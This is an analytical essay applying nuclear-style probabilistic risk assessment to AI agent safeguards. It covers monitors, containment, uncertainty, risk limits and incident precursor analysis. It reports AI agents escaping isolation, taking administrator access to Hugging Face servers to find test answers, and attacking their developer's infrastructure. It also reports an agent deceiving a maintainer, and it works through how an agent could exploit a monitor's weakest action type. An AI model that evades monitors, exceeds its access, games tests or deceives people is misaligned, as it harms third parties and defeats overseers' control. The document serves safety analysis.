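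A game model needs more information than a decision node does, because it must specify what each side wants, can do, and can see before acting. Classical game theory also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and probabilities, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* calls unrealistic. Adversarial risk analysis, the method in that paper and in Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, avoids this assumption. The defender describes the attacker's aims and beliefs with probability distributions, draws many possible attackers from them, and works out what each would do. If 60 percent of the simulated agents chose payments, 20 percent email and 20 percent reporting, the bank's risk would be 0.007. The bank could rerun the simulation for each new safeguard to see how the probabilities change, but they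 would still depend on guesses about what the agent wants and believes.

To avoid guessing about intent, the analyst can compute a worst-case bound by assuming that an attempt happens and that the adversary takes the best path. The probability of a severe outcome is then at most max *v_i* for one attempt and at most *n* times that for *n* attempts, or 0.1 for ten attempts on the bank. The analyst needs a complete list of paths and an upper limit on the probability of success for each. A red team, a group that plays the adversary and tries to win, can provide evidence, as the National Academies suggest for bioterrorism. If the real adversary is more capable than the red team, the bound may be too low.

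The bound is never lower than an ordinary tree's estimate for the same attempt, and it is much higher when one path is far weaker than the rest. It is a probability per attempt, so the yearly risk also depends on how often attempts occur. At 0.01 per attempt, ten attempts a year would lead to an average of one severe outcome every ten years, while one attempt every 1,000 years would lead to one every 100,000 years. A bank that compared the bound directly with its yearly accident risk could spend far too much defending against an adversary that rarely appears.

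### Random, systematic and strategic failures in AI

Analysts can use these methods for people who misuse AI, since those people clearly choose their path. It is harder to know when to use them for the AI system itself. Jackson and colleagues note that the main methods for estimating cybersecurity risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't account for AI systems as attackers. Many AI failures don't involve any choice of path, so an analyst needs to ask whether each failure would change if the safeguards changed.

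Some safeguard failures are plausibly random. A server times out, a reviewer is distracted, or a language model used as a monitor, whose output varies between runs, approves an action it would usually halt. For these failures, the branch probability is the share of identical trials in which the safeguard would fail, as it is for a pump, and running the check again may catch the error.

A failure is systematic if the same input always produces it. For example, engineers may have left a type of action out of the description of the agent's scope, so the monitor approves that type every time, and running the check again doesn't help. The earlier calculation gave a 0.41 chance that the monitor would miss at least one of an agent's five attempts, but it assumed independent misses. If the misses are systematic and the agent repeats the same action, all five attempts get the same verdict, and the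 probability stays at 0.1.

The company could tell random misses from systematic ones by replaying the actions the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor misses 100 of 1,000 test actions, and the company replays each missed action ten times. The monitor should miss about 100 of the 1,000 replays if its misses are random, and all 1,000 if they are systematic. A language model monitor will probably fall somewhere in between.

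For a systematic failure, the branch probability depends on the agent's work as much as on the safeguard. Suppose all 100 misses involved closed accounts, which made up 10 percent of the test actions. The miss rate of 0.1 is right only if closed accounts also make up 10 percent of the real out-of-scope actions. If the company assigns the agent to tidy up old records and that share rises to 60 percent, the miss rate rises to 0.6 and the frequency of the severe outcome rises from 0.002 to 0.012 per year, even though the monitor is unchanged. The company might not notice, because AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error in their output, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

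A failure is strategic if the agent chooses an action partly because the safeguards are unlikely to stop it. There is some evidence that agents pursue goals despite the limits placed on them. In the AISI incident of July 2026, for instance, an agent deceived a software maintainer to complete its task. But the incident doesn't establish that the agent compared safeguards and picked the weakest.

A more direct test is to close one path and count the failures on the others. Suppose that in 1,000 test runs the bank's agent goes out of scope 30 times through the payments tool and five times through email. The bank then removes the payments tool and repeats the runs. Fixed probabilities are a reasonable approximation if the email count stays near five, but not if it rises to 30. The agent may be trying the next tool after an error message rather than intending to avoid a safeguard, but the analyst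 needs to know only whether it switches. A count that stays near five is weaker evidence for fixed probabilities if the model may have recognised the test.

When an agent chooses actions that a safeguard is likely to miss, the branch shouldn't use the safeguard's average failure rate. Suppose the company's agent can take ten types of out-of-scope action, all equally common when it makes mistakes. The monitor misses 55 percent of one type and 5 percent of each of the others, so its average miss rate is still 0.1. An agent that knew this could choose the first type every time, which would raise the miss rate to 0.55. If the other safeguards worked equally well for every type, the probability of a severe outcome would rise from 0.0001 to 0.00055 per attempt. If they didn't, the company would need to calculate each type's probability along the whole path and use the highest. Multiplying together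 each safeguard's highest failure rate would overestimate the risk unless the same type of action was the hardest for all of them to stop.

Failures can also adapt to a safeguard without any choice by the agent. Suppose the company retrains its agent using the actions that the monitor halted. Before retraining, the agent starts 20 out-of-scope actions a year, of which the monitor halts 18 and misses two. Retraining eliminates 16 of the 18 halted actions but neither of the missed ones, because nobody knew about them. The agent now starts four such actions a year, but the monitor misses half of them, so the frequency of the severe outcome is still 0.002 a year. An analyst who lowered the frequency of the initiating event to four but left the miss rate at 0.1 would report 0.0004, which is five times too low.

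The company can keep its existing tree for mistakes and draw a separate one for actions that respond to the safeguards. If one of the 20 actions a year responded to the safeguards, the total frequency of the severe outcome would be 19 × 0.0001 + 0.00055, or about 0.0025 a year. If the company doesn't know whether such an action happens once a year or once in 50 years, it can report the 0.00055 separately, as the risk per attempt.

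## Uncertainty and comparison with a risk limit

The company calculated its estimate of 0.002 severe outcomes a year by multiplying five numbers, none of which it knows exactly. Suppose its directors will tolerate at most 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years (this limit is invented too). The estimate is less than half this limit, but it may exceed the limit once analysts allow for uncertainty in the five numbers and for the chance that the tree itself is wrong.

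### Propagating uncertainty through the tree

Analysts describe the uncertainty in each input with a probability distribution. They often choose a lognormal distribution and state its spread as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If the monitor's miss probability has a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 2.8, there is a 90 percent chance that it lies between 0.036 and 0.28.

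Analysts combine the inputs using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each of the five distributions, multiplies them and records the result, then repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The recorded results form a distribution for the frequency of the severe outcome. Murray and colleagues use this method for AI risks, starting from a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter.

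If all five of the company's inputs have an error factor of 2.8 and their errors are independent, the result has a median of 0.002 and an error factor of 10. The 90 percent range therefore runs from 0.0002 to 0.02 a year. This assumes the errors partly cancel. If all five estimates were too high or too low together, the error factor would be 2.8⁵, or about 172.

The assumption that estimation errors are independent is doubtful for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that a language model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others, so an analyst who underestimates its ability at one step is likely to underestimate it at all of them. Most current AI risk models assume independence anyway, partly because analysts would otherwise have to estimate a correlation for every pair of parameters, which means 10 correlations for five parameters and 45 for ten.

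The simulation also gives a mean, which for a lognormal distribution is always higher than the median:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{error factor})}{1.645}$$

With an error factor of 10, σ is 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. The company's mean is therefore 0.0053 a year, just above its limit, even though the true frequency has only a 26 percent chance of exceeding that limit.

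The NRC (1997) intended its guidelines on core damage for comparison with means. A mean gives the expected number of events. If 1,000 companies had the same estimate and uncertainty as this one, the expected total would be about 5.3 severe outcomes a year, rather than the two calculated from the median. The highest-risk 8 percent of the companies would cause about half of these. Means are also easier to combine, because adding medians does not generally give the median of the total. In *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, an NRC guide to using PRA for proposed changes to a plant's design or operation, analysts add the mean risks from separate hazards, such as fires and floods.

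The company therefore has to find out whether its experts gave means or medians, since an expert asked only for a "best guess" could have given either. If the five inputs are means with independent errors, their product is also a mean, and the company should compare 0.002 with the limit. If they are medians, it should compare 0.0053.

The mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where there is usually the least evidence. With the same median and an error factor of 100, the mean would be about 0.1 a year. A company could thus exceed its limit only because it knows so little. This gives companies a good reason to collect more data, but it also tempts them to claim narrower ranges than their evidence supports.

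### One uncertain number used twice

The earlier figure of 0.01 for two independent copies of the monitor assumes that the miss probability *p* is exactly 0.1. If the company's knowledge of *p* is instead its Beta(1, 9) prior, whose mean is 0.1, the average of *p*² is

$$E[p^2] = \frac{a(a+1)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)} = \frac{1 \times 2}{10 \times 11} \approx 0.018$$

This is almost twice as high because squaring gives large values of *p* more weight in the average. If *p* is really 0.3, both copies miss 9 percent of actions, so even a small chance of such a high value raises the average. With three copies the average is 0.0045, compared with 0.001 for a known *p*. Any common-cause failure would raise the probability further.

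A simulation should draw *p* once per round and use it for both copies. If it draws a separate value for each, the average product will be 0.01. Analysts can make the same mistake wherever one estimate appears in several places, such as a rate of wrong settings that applies to every system an engineer configures. The effect shrinks as evidence accumulates. With a Beta(100, 900) distribution, the average of *p*² is 0.0101.

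### Deciding where to spend effort

Importance measures show how much each part of the tree affects the result. One of them, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the risk would rise if a safeguard always failed:

| Safeguard | Failure probability | Severe outcomes per year if it always fails | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Containment | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20 |
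| Response team | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Affected parties | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |

The company would lose the most if containment stopped working, so it should check containment most often and be strictest about who can change its settings. When choosing which safeguard to improve, however, it should start with the one whose failure probability is cheapest to halve. A severe outcome requires all four safeguards to fail, so halving any one of their failure probabilities halves the risk. The cheapest may well be the response team's, because reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 might take only a better night rota, while reducing containment's from 0.05 to 0.025 could mean redesigning the agent's workspace.

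Another measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is roughly the share of the risk that would disappear if a component never failed. It cannot rank the four safeguards, because making any one of them perfect would remove all the risk in the tree. It is more informative inside the containment fault tree, where preventing every wrong setting would remove about 60 percent of the risk and preventing every software flaw about 40 percent. A wrong setting that was always present would multiply the risk by 20, a permanent software flaw by 4.5 and a permanently broken outbound block by 2.6.

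These figures hold only if nothing else in the tree changes. If the wrong setting also disabled the monitor, leaving the setting in place would multiply the risk by 200 instead of 20.

Importance measures can also show where more evidence would help. If containment's failure probability had an error factor of 10 and the error factors of the other four inputs stayed at 2.8, containment would account for more than half of the variance in the logarithm of the result. Another 100 tests of containment would then probably narrow the estimate more than another 100 tests of the monitor. Conversely, Jackson and colleagues point out that an inaccurate parameter matters less if varying it hardly changes the result.

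### When the model itself is wrong

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs, but all 100,000 rounds use the same tree. If the tree omits an important path, every round omits it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for errors of this kind. They argued that a published probability of catastrophe is really the probability *given that the argument behind it is sound*. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

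$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a more extreme case, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physics or the reasoning is wrong.

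The company can apply the same formula to its yearly frequency. Suppose it has 90 percent confidence in its tree and thinks the frequency would be 0.05 a year if the tree is wrong. This is slightly more than the 0.04 it would get if containment never worked. The corrected estimate is

$$0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0018 + 0.005 = 0.0068 \text{ a year}$$

The second term makes up about three-quarters of the total, which also affects which improvements are worth making. Halving the monitor's miss rate halves the risk in the tree but lowers the corrected estimate by only 13 percent, if the 0.05 stays the same. Giving the agents access to fewer important systems might help even if the analysts have misunderstood how the agents fail. If this halved the 0.05 and left the 0.002 unchanged, the corrected estimate would fall by 37 percent.

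Analysts can't easily judge how much confidence to have in a model. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the question into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately to this case, and whether the calculations are correct. For the company, the theory might be that an agent has stable failure rates, the model is the tree with its four safeguards, and the calculations are in a spreadsheet. If the probabilities that these three are sound were 0.95, 0.96 and 0.99, the overall probability would be about 0.9.

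We have some evidence on how often such work goes wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and audits have found errors in around 88 percent of working spreadsheets. Many spreadsheet errors may be harmless, so these numbers can't be put straight into the formula. But they make it hard to defend a claim that a new AI risk model has less than a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw.

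Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed model could overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it, but they argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This argument is weaker for the company's estimate of 0.002, since the true frequency could well be 0.0002. Even so, correcting an overestimate could lower the figure by at most 0.002, while correcting an underestimate could raise it by far more.

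Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument makes the correction smaller, in answer to the possible objection that it never goes away because no argument can be certain. A second team might use a different method, also have a 90 percent chance of being right, and also arrive at 0.002. If the two teams' errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 percent, and the corrected estimate would fall to about 0.0025. The estimate would fall much less if both teams relied on the same benchmark scores and experts.

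Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. They add that models that give different estimates of a risk may still show the same safeguard reducing it most. That may be all a company needs to know when choosing between safeguards, but to check whether the risk is within a limit, it also needs to know how large the risk is.

### Limits in other industries

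Limits in use differ in both the outcome they cover and the unit:

| Industry | Outcome | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

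The aviation limit is equivalent to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Per hour of operation, it is about 11 times stricter than the core damage limit. But core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, while an aircraft that can't land safely may kill everyone on board.

The NRC also limits how much a proposed change at a plant may add to the risk. If the change would increase the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. An AI company could use a similar scheme when deciding whether to give its agents new permissions.

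The NRC treats these numbers as approximate. It drew the boundaries in its charts as blurred bands, and its staff review an application more closely as the result approaches a boundary. The owner must also preserve several layers of protection and can't justify a change by the risk calculation alone, because some failures may be unforeseen. In some shutdown conditions, when the containment building is open and could not hold back a release, owners may use a core damage limit ten times stricter. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should set a stricter frequency limit for failures that it could not stop or reverse.

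In 2026 the NRC introduced Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactors that gives PRA a larger role. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must support their safety case with comprehensive risk metrics. Applicants themselves propose the metrics and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. The NRC has asked for comments on its draft guidance about which metrics and targets are acceptable, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

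Other industries don't offer an obvious risk limit to adopt for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

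### Limits proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They do not choose the numbers, and consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them.

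Whoever sets the threshold has to decide what harm it covers and over what period. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase that AI causes. That increase depends on the baseline, and if each developer compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, every developer can call its own contribution small. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but could leave out harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

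For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set the capability thresholds at which developers add protections, because developers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Developers would choose a risk threshold, model how capabilities could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

The company's response team needs a median of two hours to shut an agent down. If an agent needed only two hours after the alert to cause severe damage, the team would be too late half the time, and the tree would give 0.005 severe outcomes a year, exactly the limit. The company could therefore test how quickly each new model can cause such damage and add a safeguard if it takes two hours or less. Setting the trigger at three hours, where the tree gives about 0.0034 a year, would leave some margin for error.

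Later work has tried to make it more practical to compare risk estimates directly with a threshold. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than qualitative ones. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its developers have to review it, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to check. Jackson and colleagues describe a Bayesian network designed to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. They warn that checking a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound on the risk, while a rougher estimate may be enough to choose between safeguards.

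### The EU Code and developers' frameworks

In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate risk, but it sets no numerical limit. A company that only runs agents built on someone else's model would not be covered. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply with the EU's AI Act without following the Code. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

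Developers who sign the Code commit to modelling each systemic risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", starting from written scenarios. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can give the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A full PRA would probably satisfy this requirement, but a much simpler assessment might too.

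To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories normally define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. They also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The Code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as another example of what the margin allows for, so the margin can serve much the same purpose as the model-error correction, though signatories need not calculate it.

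If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and reassess the risk before proceeding. If it proceeds, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the company in the example, one such condition would be that an agent can cause severe damage in under two hours.

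Murray and colleagues found that developers' own frameworks in 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found the thresholds largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They gave the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, a phrase that identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. SB 53 uses numerical thresholds to define a catastrophe but does not set a tolerable frequency for one.

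### Numerical limits when the inputs are mostly judgement

The main argument for a numerical limit is that the company chooses it before seeing the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Using the same unit for different risks also helps a company divide its safety budget sensibly. If one capability threshold allows a one in 100 chance of a disaster and another allows one in 10,000, the company is probably spending too little on the first. A numerical limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date.

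A developer that releases a model has judged some level of risk acceptable, whether or not it put a number on that risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers who warned of danger also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when a decision can't be avoided, there is no alternative to using experts' probabilities, even though they are imprecise and contested.

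That is a good argument for making estimates, but a weaker one for using them to decide whether to release a model. The company's corrected estimate of 0.0068 a year is above its limit of 0.005. If the analysts raised their confidence in the tree from 90 to 94 percent, the estimate would fall to just under 0.0049, which is below the limit. No available evidence could show which percentage is right, and everyone involved would know that the directors preferred 94. Jackson and colleagues also warn that detailed models built on sparse data can give a false sense of accuracy.

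Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that limits encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest remedies such as using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and asking separate people to estimate each step. Using separate estimators makes it harder to adjust one number to get the desired total, though someone still has to choose how to combine the steps. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates become more reliable.

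The company could require its directors to commission an outside review and approve the release themselves if the estimate is above the limit of 0.005 a year or its 90 percent range includes the limit. Analysts could not avoid these requirements by raising their confidence in the tree to 94 percent, because the range from 0.0002 to 0.02 would still include the limit.

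## Measuring how close an incident came to catastrophe

The company would wait 500 years on average for a severe outcome, but actions that get past one or two safeguards are much more common. An analyst can put each of these incidents through the event tree and calculate how likely it was to end severely. Without this calculation, managers may count the incidents as successes, because they usually end without harm. The NRC has analysed reactor incidents this way since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme.

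### From an incident report to a probability

Plant owners have to report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read 100 to 200 of these reports a year and screen out about 85 percent, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). They keep a report if, for example, the plant lost outside power, a safety system failed, or their experience suggests the event could have led to core damage. An NRC analyst then reviews each remaining report. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show the event was minor.

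For the rest, the analyst changes the plant's risk model to match what happened, using a rule that the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls "failure memory". The analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the initiating event and to every failure that occurred, including operators' mistakes. Safeguards that worked or weren't needed keep their normal failure probabilities.

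The analyst allows for the failure of safeguards that worked during the incident. The calculation is meant to show how likely core damage would be if the same failures happened again, and a generator that started this time might not start next time. If the analyst treated every success as certain, any incident that ended safely would have a core damage probability of zero.

Suppose the company's monitor and containment both fail, and the response team shuts the agent down in time. The response team and the affected parties keep their normal failure probabilities, so the conditional probability of a severe outcome is

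$$1 \times 1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

If the monitor fails but containment holds, the probability is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001. The analyst must not treat the incident as worse than it was. For example, if pump A failed, the analyst can't assume in the main calculation that pump B failed instead, even if losing pump B would have been more dangerous.

The first calculation leaves out attempts to recover what failed. The analyst then looks for recovery actions the crew could have taken and credits those that meet the usual conditions, such as a clear cue and enough time. If an engineer could have tried to restore containment, with a 0.3 chance of failing, the company's estimate would fall from 0.02 to 0.006.

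A second analyst checks every result. If the event is a precursor, the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

### Safeguards that fail without an incident

A safeguard can also fail when nothing else is going wrong. The NRC calls this a degraded condition and calculates how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The two measures are

$$\text{CCDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{initiating event and observed failures})$$

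$$\Delta\text{CDP} = \text{CCDP} - \text{CDP}$$

CCDP is the conditional core damage probability. In the second formula, it covers the period of the fault, and CDP is the normal core damage probability over the same period. The analyst subtracts CDP because that risk would have existed without the fault.

For an AI agent, the increase in the probability of a severe outcome is approximately

$$\Delta P \approx f\,t\,\bigl[P(\text{severe} \mid \text{action, safeguard failed}) - P(\text{severe} \mid \text{action})\bigr]$$

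where *f* is the frequency of out-of-scope actions and *t* is how long the safeguard was out of service. Suppose the company discovers that its monitor has been off for 30 days. It would expect about 1.64 out-of-scope actions in that time. Without the monitor, each has a 0.001 chance of ending severely instead of 0.0001, so the fault added 1.64 × 0.0009, or about 0.0015. The result is the same even if no agent went out of scope during those 30 days.

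Faults can be much worse when they overlap than when they occur at different times. Suppose containment was also out of service for 20 of the 30 days. The two faults add about 0.0036 when analysed separately but about 0.022, six times as much, when analysed together, because for 20 days neither safeguard was available to stop an out-of-scope action. The NRC's analysts therefore search for other faults at the same plant during the same period, including equipment that was out of service for planned maintenance. The agency's inspection process usually assesses each fault separately and would miss the combined effect.

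To find *t*, the company has to determine when the monitor stopped working. If it stages a test action every month, a silent failure can't last much longer than a month without someone noticing. The 2008 procedure counts at most one year of exposure, so a three-year fault can get the same score as a one-year fault. That could understate the risk from a safeguard nobody tests.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the threshold for a precursor at a probability of one in a million. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an important precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

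For initiating events, the basic threshold can be higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. The NRC calculated a CCDP of six in a million, but did not count the fire as a precursor because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million, the CCDP for a shutdown in which the plant permanently loses one of its normal means of cooling. At the company, every out-of-scope action has at least a 0.0001 chance of ending severely, so all 20 a year would qualify at a threshold of 0.0001. At 0.001, only the two or so that get past the monitor would qualify.

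### What the reactor programme has found

The first ASP study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Analysts used these to estimate that severe core damage would happen 0.0023 times per reactor-year, or about once every 430 years at a single reactor. The estimate for 1980 and 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident had led to safety improvements, was about 14 times lower. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

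Plant owners filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Initial screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine of those events were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an NRC inspection of a failed diesel generator, for which the owner had filed no report.

Over the ten years to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. A count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of safety. A plant could halve its number of precursors and still become more dangerous if one of those remaining was serious enough.

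The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was released on 16 June 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) published the same day reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Those criteria include significant precursors, so the NRC apparently found none that year. As of 2024, the most recent significant precursor on its list was from 2002, when several faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, including damage to the reactor vessel head, had a combined score of six in 1,000.

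### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour damaged all six lines supplying outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety equipment for about 25 hours. During the night, debris clogged the strainer that filters cooling water for one generator. Operators bypassed the strainer, the generator kept running, and the core was not damaged.

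Hunter (2021), in *Final ASP Analysis*, nevertheless calculated a CCDP of 0.0008, or one in 1,250. This is one of the two events that dominate the ten-year total. Hunter mapped the storm onto the plant's model like this:

| What happened | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| The plant lost outside power | Certain |
| One strainer clogged | Certain |
| Operators bypassed the clogged strainer | 0.001 chance of failure |
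| A fire pump was out for maintenance | Unavailable, but operators could restore it |
| Outside power did not return within 12 hours | Certain |
| Workers could have restored outside power within 24 hours | 0.002 chance of failure |
| Both diesel generators worked | Normal failure probabilities |

Operators had an alarm, a written procedure and an estimated hour to bypass the strainer, and the bypass took them about 15 minutes. Hunter therefore gave generous credit for this action. Because debris is a shared cause of failure, he also used a higher probability that both strainers would clog together. He took that probability from past events in which environmental causes clogged strainers, about 13 percent of which affected both strainers of a pair.

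The most likely path to core damage made up about 35 percent of the total probability. On this path, both generators and both high-pressure pumping systems fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. Duane Arnold was especially vulnerable to losing both generators because it had no second reactor on site to draw power from.

On several other paths, operators could have used the plant's portable pumps and generators, which they had not needed during the storm. Reliable failure data for this equipment did not exist, so Hunter assumed that it would fail three times as often as permanently installed equipment. He then changed this and other uncertain assumptions to see how the result would change:

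| Assumption | Mean CCDP |
|---|---|
| Final analysis | 0.0008 |
| No credit for portable equipment | 0.0078 |
| Operators five times as likely to make mistakes with it | 0.0019 |
| Operators five times less likely to make mistakes with it | 0.0006 |
| Portable equipment fails ten times as often as installed equipment | 0.0012 |
| Unfiltered water doubles one generator's chance of stopping | 0.0015 |

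Portable equipment reduced the estimated risk from losses of outside power by about 90 percent. Wood and colleagues found a reduction of 49 percent, but their figure also covered other kinds of accident.

The credit also affected how the NRC classified the storm. At 0.0008, the storm was just below the threshold for a significant precursor. Without credit for portable equipment, it would have been at almost eight times the threshold. It would also have crossed the threshold if operators were five times as likely to make mistakes with the equipment, and the model's error probabilities were only placeholders that its developers had judged reasonable. The 90 percent range from uncertainty in the inputs, 0.0001 to 0.002, also includes the threshold. The storm much more clearly qualifies as an important precursor, because every figure in the table is above 0.0001.

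NRC staff then modelled a similar storm at eight plants of different designs to learn about other plants, as the NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* describes. After a serious incident with one kind of AI agent, a company could model a similar incident with the other kinds it runs.

### Which safeguards failed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to measure hacking ability in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents broke in to look for answers to the test exercises. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

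OpenAI had switched off the filters and automatic reviews it uses in its products to test the models' full abilities. This left isolation as the main technical safeguard, but isolation had already failed in other runs. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test. The staff on call investigated and advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning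 signs.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Some safeguards held, or at least did not fail. Access controls stopped one agent from reading more of Hugging Face's systems. Another agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached a released product. Code review worked if a reviewer rejected the change, but it was not tested if the agent withdrew it. Under the NRC's rule, code review keeps its normal failure probability in both cases.

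Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure in a separate incident. Investigators found the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and stopped the tests. Without the separate attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection, although Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

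| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| From the first June alert to stopping the tests | 23 days |
| From renewed internet access to OpenAI's July alert | 11 days |
| From the start of the intrusion to Hugging Face's disclosure | 5 days |
| From the start of the intrusion to OpenAI finding the connection | 9 days |

Shutting down the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it later found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. A company that takes credit for withdrawing a model should therefore check that it can find every copy.

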